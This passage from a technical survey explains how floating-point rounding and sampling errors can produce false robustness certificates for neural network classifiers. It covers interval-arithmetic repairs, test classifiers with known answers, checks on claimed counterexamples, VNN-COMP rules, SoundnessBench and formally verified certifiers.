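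Rounding may not explain all of the verifier results. Since the steps were 10⁻⁵ long, the boundary could be up to 10⁻⁵ closer than the radius submitted for certification. A verifier that certifies this radius may therefore be wrong by much more than the last few digits. Optimization solvers also allow small violations of their constraints, commonly about 10⁻⁶, and this tolerance could explain many of the mixed-integer failures. The certificate is false in either case, but higher-precision arithmetic would not fix a loose tolerance.

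Jin and colleagues attacked unaltered test images, whereas Jia and Rinard first darkened theirs until a verifier could only just certify them. Jin and colleagues also report attacks on randomized smoothing, but Voráček and Hein dispute that result.

### Why subtracting a small constant fails

Subtracting a billionth from the computed radius may not be enough to make up for the error in it, because the size of that error depends on the classifier and the input. A billionth would cover an error in the 13th decimal place, but the error can be much larger.

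Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs, weights of 1 and 1, and a bias of −16,777,216. For the input (16,777,216, 3), the exact score is 3 and the boundary is 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 away. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 3 falls halfway between two representable numbers and rounds up to 16,777,220, so the program calculates a score of 4 and a radius of 2.83. Lowering the first input by 2 and the second by 1.75 is a change of length 2.66, which is less than the calculated radius, yet it makes the score negative in both exact and single-precision arithmetic. To be safe, the program would have needed to subtract 0.71, a quarter of its radius.

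Jin and colleagues give an example in which the error in the radius reaches about 1,000. Every weight is 3.3 × 10⁻⁹, while the input values and the bias are 3.3 × 10⁹. The radius is between about 3 × 10¹⁶ and 2 × 10¹⁷, so the relative error is less than one part in ten trillion. The example still rules out a fixed allowance for the error, because double-precision numbers near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart and subtracting 0.1 from the radius does not change it.

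Floating-point error can make the certified radius unlimited. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that this error makes GloRo's Lipschitz certifier code compute a Lipschitz constant of 0 for networks with very small weights. The certifier compares the margin with this constant multiplied by the radius, so any positive margin passes at every radius. An attacker can cause this by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next, which hardly changes what the network does.

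### Interval arithmetic

Rounded interval arithmetic tracks the error in each calculation by replacing every number with a lower and an upper limit that enclose the exact value. Each operation rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, and standard floating-point hardware supports both kinds of rounding. In the toy eight-bit format, 1/3 becomes the interval [0.328125, 0.34375], whose limits are neighbouring numbers in that format.

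Adding two intervals adds the lower limits and the upper limits. Dividing one positive interval by another gives

[a₁, a₂] / [b₁, b₂] = [a₁/b₂, a₂/b₁],

because the quotient is smallest when the numerator is as small as possible and the denominator as large as possible.

Applied to the classifier with the large bias, the calculation in single precision goes as follows:

1. The sum 16,777,216 + 3 becomes [16,777,218, 16,777,220].
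2. Adding the bias gives a score between 2 and 4.
3. The norm of the weights, √2, lies between 1.4142135 and 1.4142137.
4. Dividing the score by the norm gives a radius between 1.41 and 2.83.

The program reports the lower limit, 1.41, which is safe but well below the true distance of 2.12. Double precision would give almost exactly 2.12 because it can store the sum without rounding.

Jin and colleagues prove that the lower limit of a radius computed with interval arithmetic is a valid radius for any certifier that is sound in real arithmetic and whose radius formula uses only operations that have sound interval versions. An interval version is sound if its result always contains the exact result for any numbers in the input intervals. The program starts with intervals that contain the exact inputs, and each operation returns an interval that contains the exact result, so the final interval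 contains the exact radius R. Its lower limit cannot exceed R, and any radius smaller than a valid one is also valid.

When they recalculated the radii of the random linear classifiers with PyInterval, a Python library for interval arithmetic, the attack success rate fell to 0% for every input size in both threat models. The theorem alone does not guarantee this result, because it covers rounding in the certifier but not in the classifier. It also concerns the true length of a perturbation, whereas the weak model accepts perturbations whose length has been understated by rounding. In these tests, the intervals were evidently wide enough to cover both errors.

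### A sound radius for smoothing

Jin and colleagues applied their repair only to linear classifiers. In smoothing, the votes already include the network's rounding, so the program needs lower bounds on p and Φ⁻¹(p), and must round the final product down. The PyInterval functions they list include the square root, exponential and logarithm, but not Φ⁻¹.

A program can avoid the need for a guaranteed Φ⁻¹ routine by checking its answer in the other direction. Φ rises steadily, so a proposed value r is safe whenever Φ(r) ≤ p. The program can take r from any ordinary library, lower it slightly and confirm the inequality with interval arithmetic. For positive r,

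Φ(r) = ½ + (e^(−r²/2)/√(2π)) · (r + r³/3 + r⁵/(3·5) + r⁷/(3·5·7) + …).

This formula uses only operations that PyInterval provides. All the terms are positive, so stopping early makes the sum too low, and the program has to add an upper bound on the remaining terms. Once the terms start shrinking, the ratio of each term to the previous one keeps falling, so a geometric series bounds the remainder. At r = 3.8, the remainder after thirty terms is below 10⁻¹⁰.

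The same trick works for the confidence bound. A proposed p is safe if the probability of getting at least k votes under p is at most α. For a unanimous vote of 100,000 with σ = 0.5, the whole calculation is:

1. Propose p = 0.99993. The chance of a unanimous vote would be 0.99993^100000 ≈ 0.00091, which is below 0.001, so p is safe.
2. Propose r = 3.81. Φ(3.81) is 0.9999305, which is greater than p, so the program rejects it.
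3. Propose r = 3.80. Φ(3.80) is 0.9999277, so r is safe.
4. Multiply by σ and round down. The certified radius is 1.90.

More digits in p and r would bring the result closer to 1.9057. Multiplying by 0.5 is exact in binary, but a σ of 0.12 cannot be represented exactly, so the program must use the same σ value it used to generate the noise and round the product down.

An implementation that uses ordinary library functions can reserve part of α for their numerical errors. If the program calculates the bound with α = 0.000999 but reports α = 0.001, a unanimous vote of 100,000 leaves room for an error of about 10⁻⁸ in p. For this sample size, an accuracy of 5 × 10⁻⁹ in the confidence-bound routine and 10⁻⁷ in the Φ⁻¹ routine is enough. Good double-precision routines are designed for much smaller errors, but the certificate still depends on a guarantee of their accuracy, which tests on random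 inputs don't provide. For this unanimous vote, the reserve lowers the radius by only about 0.00004σ.

### Measuring a perturbation

Checking a perturbation against a certificate requires an upper bound on the perturbation's length, because an underestimate can make a valid certificate look false. Low-precision arithmetic can cause a large underestimate. If every colour value of an ImageNet image changes by 0.0001, the true length is 0.039. In half precision, each squared change is 10⁻⁸, which rounds to zero, so the calculated length is also zero.

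For ordinary 8-bit images, a program can measure a perturbation without rounding. It subtracts the brightness levels of the two images, squares the differences and adds them up as integers. The perturbation lies within radius R if this sum is at most (255R)². At a radius of 0.5, the limit is 16,256.25, so a sum of 16,256 is inside and 16,257 is outside. The sum for an ImageNet image can reach 9.8 billion, which overflows a 32-bit integer, so the program needs a 64-bit integer.

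When inputs are not whole numbers, the computed length of the perturbation needs an error bound. Murray computes a suitable one by adding up the squares in double precision, increasing the total by the largest possible rounding error, and rounding the square root up. For n values, the relative error of the sum is at most about n × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Even for an ImageNet image, this increases the length by less than one part in 100 billion. If subtracting the two images does not give exact results, that error must be bounded too.

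Similarly, Lipschitz certifiers overstate the radius if they understate the spectral norm of a weight matrix (its largest stretching factor). The common method, power iteration, repeatedly applies the matrix to a vector and measures how much the vector grows, so its estimates approach the norm from below. A matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged has norm 2, but power iteration starting from (1, 1) gives 1.58, then 1.84, then 1.96.

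Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Replacing the matrix M with MᵀM squares the spectral norm, and taking a square root afterwards undoes the squaring. Repeating this step tightens the upper limit. For the same matrix, the limit is 2.236 at the start, 2.031 after one repetition and 2.001 after two. Without these repetitions, the limits that Murray tested were 4 to 16 times too high for each hidden layer, and multiplying them over all the layers would have left nothing to certify.

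Murray's double-precision version of this calculation is much faster than the exact-fraction version by Tobler and colleagues, and the two agree to within 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

### How much violations at the edge matter

An attacker gains almost nothing from a violation in the 13th decimal place. In the MNIST example, the attacker could make the perturbation slightly longer than the certified radius, where the certificate no longer applies. The image would look the same and still be misclassified. Jin and colleagues also knew of no certified classifier in actual use when they wrote the paper. But the violation does disprove the claim that no adversarial example exists within the stated radius, which matters if a formal proof or a safety case relies on that exact number.

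The effect is even smaller for smoothing in double precision, because the confidence bound normally leaves a margin much larger than the rounding error. If the true p is 0.9, a typical vote of 100,000 samples understates the radius by about 0.017σ. Rounding matters only when sampling error has already used up this margin. For a unanimous vote, rounding p raises the failure probability from 0.001 by at most about five parts in a trillion.

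With 8-bit images, rounding p in double precision rarely changes which images a certificate covers. At σ = 0.5 and a unanimous vote, the limit on the sum of squared brightness changes is about 236,000, and the rounding can raise it by at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Since the sum is always a whole number, this adds images to only about one in 40 million certificates, assuming the limit's digits after the decimal point are effectively random. In single precision, the limit can be up to 13 too high, so the certificate can cover images that it should exclude.

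## Testing an implementation and checking claimed counterexamples

A faulty smoothing program usually runs without an error message and prints plausible radii. The easiest way to find the fault is to replace the neural network with a base classifier simple enough that the tester can work out its true radius by hand. If the program reports a larger radius, something is wrong, and the size of the excess often indicates the cause.

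### Four classifiers with known answers

The first classifier returns the same class for every input. All the votes agree, so one run is enough to check the radius, which should be 3.81σ with 100,000 votes and α = 0.001. A result of 3.84σ means that the program doubled α, and 4.35σ means that it used the confidence level in place of α. An infinite radius suggests that the program used the raw vote share or a normal approximation, or stored the probability in half precision. A result of 2.52σ comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a sound but unnecessarily small radius.

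The second classifier returns one of two classes with equal probability, so the program should abstain. A correct program may still issue a certificate in a share α of runs, or about 10 in 10,000. It would issue 21 or more by chance in about one of every 600 tests of 10,000 runs, so a count that high is good evidence of a fault.

The coin should use the program's own noise so that the test also detects repeated seeds. For an input of zero, the classifier can return class A if the first colour value of the noisy copy is positive and class B if it is negative. Integer noise is exactly zero about once in 320 draws at σ = 0.5, so a separate coin has to decide those copies. If every batch of 1,000 contains the same noise, the program counts 1,000 coin tosses as 100,000 and certifies thousands of the 10,000 runs. If the seed is also the same in every run, the program certifies either none of the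 runs or all 10,000.

Testing with a fair coin cannot reveal errors that occur only when the vote is nearly unanimous. Finding those errors requires a biased coin, such as one that returns class A with probability 0.99993. A correct program overstates this probability when all 100,000 votes agree, which happens in about 9 of 10,000 runs. A program that uses the normal approximation overstates it in about 300 of 10,000 runs.

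The third classifier is linear. Its smoothed version has the same decision boundary, so the true radius is the distance to that boundary. Suppose the output depends on one colour value, which is at brightness level 100, and changes at 227.5. The distance is 127.5 levels, or exactly 0.5 on a 0–1 scale. Because the threshold lies halfway between two levels, the test also works with integer noise. With σ = 0.5, the true class probability is Φ(1) ≈ 0.841. From 100,000 votes, the program should report a radius of about 0.493, and nearly all runs should fall between 0.486 and 0.500.

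This test checks the scale of the noise, which the first two tests do not check. If the program adds the noise after dividing the colour values by 0.25, it reports about 1.8. If it passes the variance, 0.25, to a sampler that takes the standard deviation, it reports about 0.99. Repeating the test at several distances also checks the shape of the noise.

A linear classifier that compares two colour values can reveal noise that is not independent. If the program draws one noise value per image and adds it to every colour value, the difference between any two colour values stays the same. The vote is therefore unanimous, and the program reports a certified radius of 1.90 however close the image is to the decision boundary.

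| Fault | Constant classifier | Fair coin, certificates in 10,000 runs | Linear classifier at distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.81σ | About 10 | About 0.493 |
| Raw vote share used as p | Infinite | About 5,000 | About 0.500 |
| Normal approximation | Infinite | About 10 | About 0.493 |
| α doubled | 3.84σ | About 20 | About 0.493 |
| Same votes select and certify the class | 3.81σ | About 20 | About 0.493 |
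| Same noise in all 100 batches, new seed for each run | 3.81σ | Thousands | 0.493 on average, with ten times the usual spread |
| Noise added after division by 0.25 | 3.81σ | About 10 | About 1.8 |

The coin test often misses faults that only double the failure probability. In 10,000 runs, a program with such a fault issues 20 certificates on average, but it stays below the threshold of 21 more than half the time. In 100,000 runs, it issues about 200 certificates instead of 100, which is easy to detect.

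None of these classifiers reacts to the last digits of its input, so none can reveal the gaps that rounded addition leaves. The fourth classifier, Voráček and Hein's one-dimensional example, does react to those digits. It recognises numbers that could be noisy versions of 210/255. The tester certifies the input 210/255 and then evaluates the smoothed classifier at 0. If it returns class 0 there, the certified radius must not exceed 0.82. The standard procedure gives a larger radius, while Voráček and Hein's sound version gives 0.6.

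A program can pass this fourth test for the wrong reason. Mixing single and double precision makes the false certificate disappear, but the addition is still as unsound as before. The tester should therefore first run the standard procedure in the same setting and confirm that it fails.

All four tests leave out the network, so they cannot detect a batch normalization layer that is still in training mode. The tester can check for this by running the same 1,000 noisy copies of an image through the network twice, once on their own and once mixed with copies of other images, and comparing the votes copy by copy.

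### Judging a claimed counterexample

An attacker may report an image x′ that lies within the certified radius of x but gets a different class. For a network verifier that analyses the weights, one run of the network at x′ is enough to determine the class. Smoothing is harder to check because the smoothed classifier g can't be observed directly, and a sampled vote at x′ can give the wrong class by chance. A sound check has five steps.

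1. Recompute the distance between x and x′ as the program stores them. For 8-bit images, integers give an exact answer. For other inputs, use an upper bound on the distance.
2. Draw fresh votes at x′ and compute a confidence bound there too. A simple majority is not enough. With 100,000 votes and an error probability of 0.001, the new class needs about 50,500.
3. Correct for the number of candidates. If the attacker tried 1,000 images and reports the best one, each may use an error probability of only one in a million, which raises the requirement to about 50,750 votes.
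4. Certify x again with fresh noise, because the original certificate may be one of the failures that α allows.
5. Do all of this with the precision, batch size, software and device of the original certificate.

The second step needs a small change when there are many classes, since the new class can win with fewer than half the votes. The checker can then count only the votes for the old and new classes. If these total m, the new class needs about m/2 + 1.55√m votes.

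The third step takes less computation if the attacker uses the first votes only to choose the most promising candidate, then draws 100,000 new votes for that candidate alone. The requirement then returns to 50,500, however many candidates the search tried.

The fourth step matters most when someone has searched a whole test set, because a thorough attacker will find some of the few certificates that are overstated by chance. If x′ really has a different class, a correct program will certify x beyond x′ a second time with probability at most 0.001, even if the attacker picked x because its first certificate was overstated. Khilji and colleagues used similar reasoning when they drew fresh samples at both images.

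Once a counterexample has passed all five steps, the checker can look for its cause by changing one part of the program at a time. If the counterexample disappears with integer noise, the fault is in how the program samples or adds the noise. If it disappears when the program uses interval arithmetic to compute the radius, the fault is in the original radius computation.

The organisers of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, have had to settle similar disputes. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. If two tools disagree, the one that denies robustness has to produce a valid counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the limits on the input by a small tolerance, which meant that two tools could disagree and both be right. With a limit of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.0001, for example, one tool could correctly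 prove robustness up to 0.1 while another found an adversarial example at 0.10005.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the stricter rule that replaced this. The input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise a tool that claimed robustness. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run rounds its results, so an input extremely close to the boundary may count as a counterexample in one version of the software but not another.

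### The disputed attack on smoothing

Jin and colleagues report that their rounding search also breaks randomized smoothing, with success rates of up to 21.11%. If rounding alone caused these failures in an ordinary network, it would be a far more serious problem than violations in the 13th decimal place.

They trained a small network with 100 hidden units to separate the handwritten digits 0 and 1, and certified 2,115 test images with α = 0.001. For each image they looked for a perturbation that fools the base classifier, then generated 1,000 neighbours of that perturbation, differing only in the last digits of their values. They ran the smoothed classifier on every neighbour and counted the attack as a success if the classifier gave a different class to at least one neighbour within the certified radius. The table gives the number of successes.

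| σ | 100 votes | 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 2,111 (0.24%) | 1 of 2,115 (0.05%) |
| 3 | 182 of 2,066 (8.81%) | 8 of 2,113 (0.38%) |
| 5 | 273 of 1,606 (17.00%) | 54 of 2,109 (2.56%) |
| 7 | 220 of 1,042 (21.11%) | 99 of 2,066 (4.79%) |

Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result and suggest two explanations. Jin and colleagues' description implies that they took the class with the most votes as the smoothed classifier's answer, without a confidence bound. They also evaluated many candidates per image without correcting for the number of tries. The second and third of the five steps are therefore missing.

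These omissions can produce many false successes. Suppose the original class still has a 60% chance of winning each vote at the perturbed image, so the certificate is true there. It will lose a 100-vote poll about 1.7% of the time. The 1,000 neighbours are practically the same image, so if each gets fresh noise, the attack effectively repeats that poll 1,000 times and should produce about 17 false successes. One is enough for the image to count as broken. A proper test would have required the new class to win about 74 of the 100 votes.

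With 10,000 votes, a class with a 60% chance almost never loses. Only candidates within about two percentage points of one half can change class by luck. The success rate should therefore fall steeply as the number of votes grows, and it does at every noise level. Rounding errors would not produce this pattern, because they don't shrink with more votes, and more votes usually give a larger radius, which leaves the attacker more room.

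The allowed failures cannot explain the numbers either, because α = 0.001 permits about one overstated certificate in 1,042, not 220. The rise with σ, however, is consistent with luck. Colour values in these images lie between 0 and 1, so noise with σ = 7 obscures the digit and leaves many votes close to a tie.

This is strong evidence that most of the successes were sampling errors, though not proof that all were. Jin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not study how the success rate relates to the failure probability, and they do not appear to have answered the two objections in print. Drawing 100,000 fresh votes at the winning candidate for each of the 220 images would settle the matter with little compute, since it takes 22 million runs of a very small network. Voráček and Hein add that if the attack works, it is one more reason to use their repair. The dispute doesn't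 affect Jin and colleagues' attacks on linear classifiers and network verifiers, which do not depend on votes.

### Planted counterexamples

Testing is harder for certifiers that analyse a network's weights. On a difficult network, one tool may report a proof that no other tool can confirm or refute. This happened at VNN-COMP in 2023 with a set of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case, and nobody found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

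In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) made such errors detectable by training networks that contain known counterexamples. They chose a random point near the edge of each permitted region and a wrong class for it. They then trained the network to misclassify that point by a small margin but classify everything else in the region correctly, including the perturbations that attacks had found in the last 300 rounds of training. They kept a planted counterexample only if strong attacks, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, failed to find it. The benchmark has 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It also includes ordinary cases without a planted point, so that developers can't assume that every claim of robustness is wrong.

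Three well-known verifiers claimed proofs for some of the planted cases:

- α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, falsely verified all ten cases on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of values with its mean.
- NeuralSAT made the same ten errors in one of its two modes.
- The 2023 version of Marabou falsely verified 29 of 30 cases on three networks, two of them vision transformers.

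The errors in the first two verifiers came from auto_LiRPA, a software library both used, which handled neighbouring pooling patches as if they never overlapped. When patches did overlap, the library calculated wrong bounds without a warning. The developers fixed this after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to the solver Gurobi.

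Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would not have exposed the pooling error, because both gave the same wrong answer. Similarly, two smoothing programs that call the same routine for the confidence bound or the Gaussian noise are not independent checks of each other.

The planted points are better for finding programming mistakes than rounding errors. On the two networks that Zhou and colleagues measured, the points lie on average 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ and 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ inside the wrong class. These margins are small enough to make the points hard for an attack to find, but they are thousands of times larger than a typical single-precision error, so a verifier could ignore rounding altogether and still pass. Finding rounding errors requires networks built to magnify them, such as those of Zombori and colleagues or Murray's networks with large biases.

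Keeping the answers secret also matters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) discloses that the competition included a version of the benchmark in which every case has a counterexample. This version is useful for catching honest mistakes, but a tool could pass by refusing to certify anything in it.

These networks cannot test a smoothing program. Each hidden counterexample lies in a tiny region of the base classifier's input space, and almost none of the noisy copies land in it. The smoothed classifier may therefore be robust there, in which case a certificate would be correct. A tester can use the linear classifier instead, because the tester knows exactly where its answer changes.

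### What machine-checked certifiers prove

Tests can find faults but cannot show that there are none, which is what formal verification aims to do. The developer writes a mathematical statement of what the program should guarantee, and a proof checker checks every step of the proof that the program meets it. The guarantee still depends on the proof's assumptions, which are called the trust boundary.

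Tobler and colleagues verified the certifier program, which calculates in exact fractions. They state that their proof assumes the network also computes in real arithmetic. Murray's false certificates depend on this assumption failing, so they do not contradict the proof. Murray rechecked every reported pair of inputs in exact arithmetic, independently of the search that found it.

Murray's own theorems cover a network whose arithmetic rounds, and the proof checker Rocq has confirmed them. The proofs build on LAProof, an existing library of verified results about rounding in linear algebra, and their only new assumptions are standard properties of spectral norms. But the certifier that processes actual networks is a separate, unverified Python program. A mistake in translating the theorems into Python could therefore produce false certificates even though the proofs are correct.

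The theorems have conditions that are easy to overlook. The activation function must not introduce rounding, which allows ReLU but excludes sigmoid and tanh. The hardware must round to the nearest floating-point number. Murray's extension to systems that replace very small results with zero has not been checked in Rocq.

Murray developed the theory, the Rocq proofs and the Python program with the help of generative AI. This matters little for the proofs, because Rocq accepts only valid steps, whoever wrote them, but the Python program has no comparable check. Rocq also cannot check whether a definition describes the intended network or whether an axiom is true, so Murray audited the definitions, the axioms and the main theorem statements by hand.

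| | Tobler and colleagues | Murray |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked | The certifier program | The theory of rounding and the certification rule |
| Arithmetic of the network in the proof | Real | Floating point |
| Main things left to trust | That rounding in the network is harmless | The Python program and the properties of spectral norms |

A user would like a verified program whose theorem also covers the network as it really runs. This may be easier for smoothing in one respect, because the votes already include the network's rounding, so the proof would not have to analyse the network. It would have to cover the list of breakpoints for integer noise, the count, the confidence bound and the radius, all of which are short calculations. The user would still have to trust that the random bits are fair, that the votes do not affect one another and that the deployed network is the one that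 produced the votes.

### What a published certificate should disclose

A radius can't be checked without the number of votes, the count for the winning class, α and σ, which let anyone recompute it. A count of 99,990 out of 100,000, with α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, supports a radius of 1.74. If the certificate gives 1.75, the publisher has rounded up.

Checking the votes themselves takes more information:

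- The classifier: its exact weights, all processing before and after the noise, the numerical precision, the batch size, the software versions and the device.
- The guarantee: the norm, the units of the radius, and whether the noise was added to raw pixels or to standardized values.
- The noise: the generator and the sampler, whether the noise was floating-point or integer, and whether several images shared it.
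- The seed: its value, who chose it, and whether that person had already seen the classifier and the images. If the noise will be used again, the publisher should withhold the seed until the last certification is finished.
- The statistics: the selection votes, the type of confidence bound, the rule for stopping, and how many seeds or noise levels the publisher tried before settling on this result.
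- The test images: whether the developer of the classifier had access to them beforehand.
- The deployed system: how many votes it takes for each prediction and when it abstains, since a user sees those votes and not the ideal answer of g.

For a certifier that analyses the weights, the publisher should report the arithmetic that the proof assumes, the solver's tolerances and which parts of the program a proof checker has confirmed, instead of the details about noise and votes.

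The program can automatically write most of this to a small file. A company that wants to keep its weights secret can publish a cryptographic hash of the weights file instead, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor with access to the weights can then confirm that they are the ones the certificate covers.

Cullen and colleagues argue that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can create a security risk by raising users' expectations. Reports of a certified radius should therefore include the failure probability, the assumptions about arithmetic and randomness, and a warning that a certified answer may be wrong.
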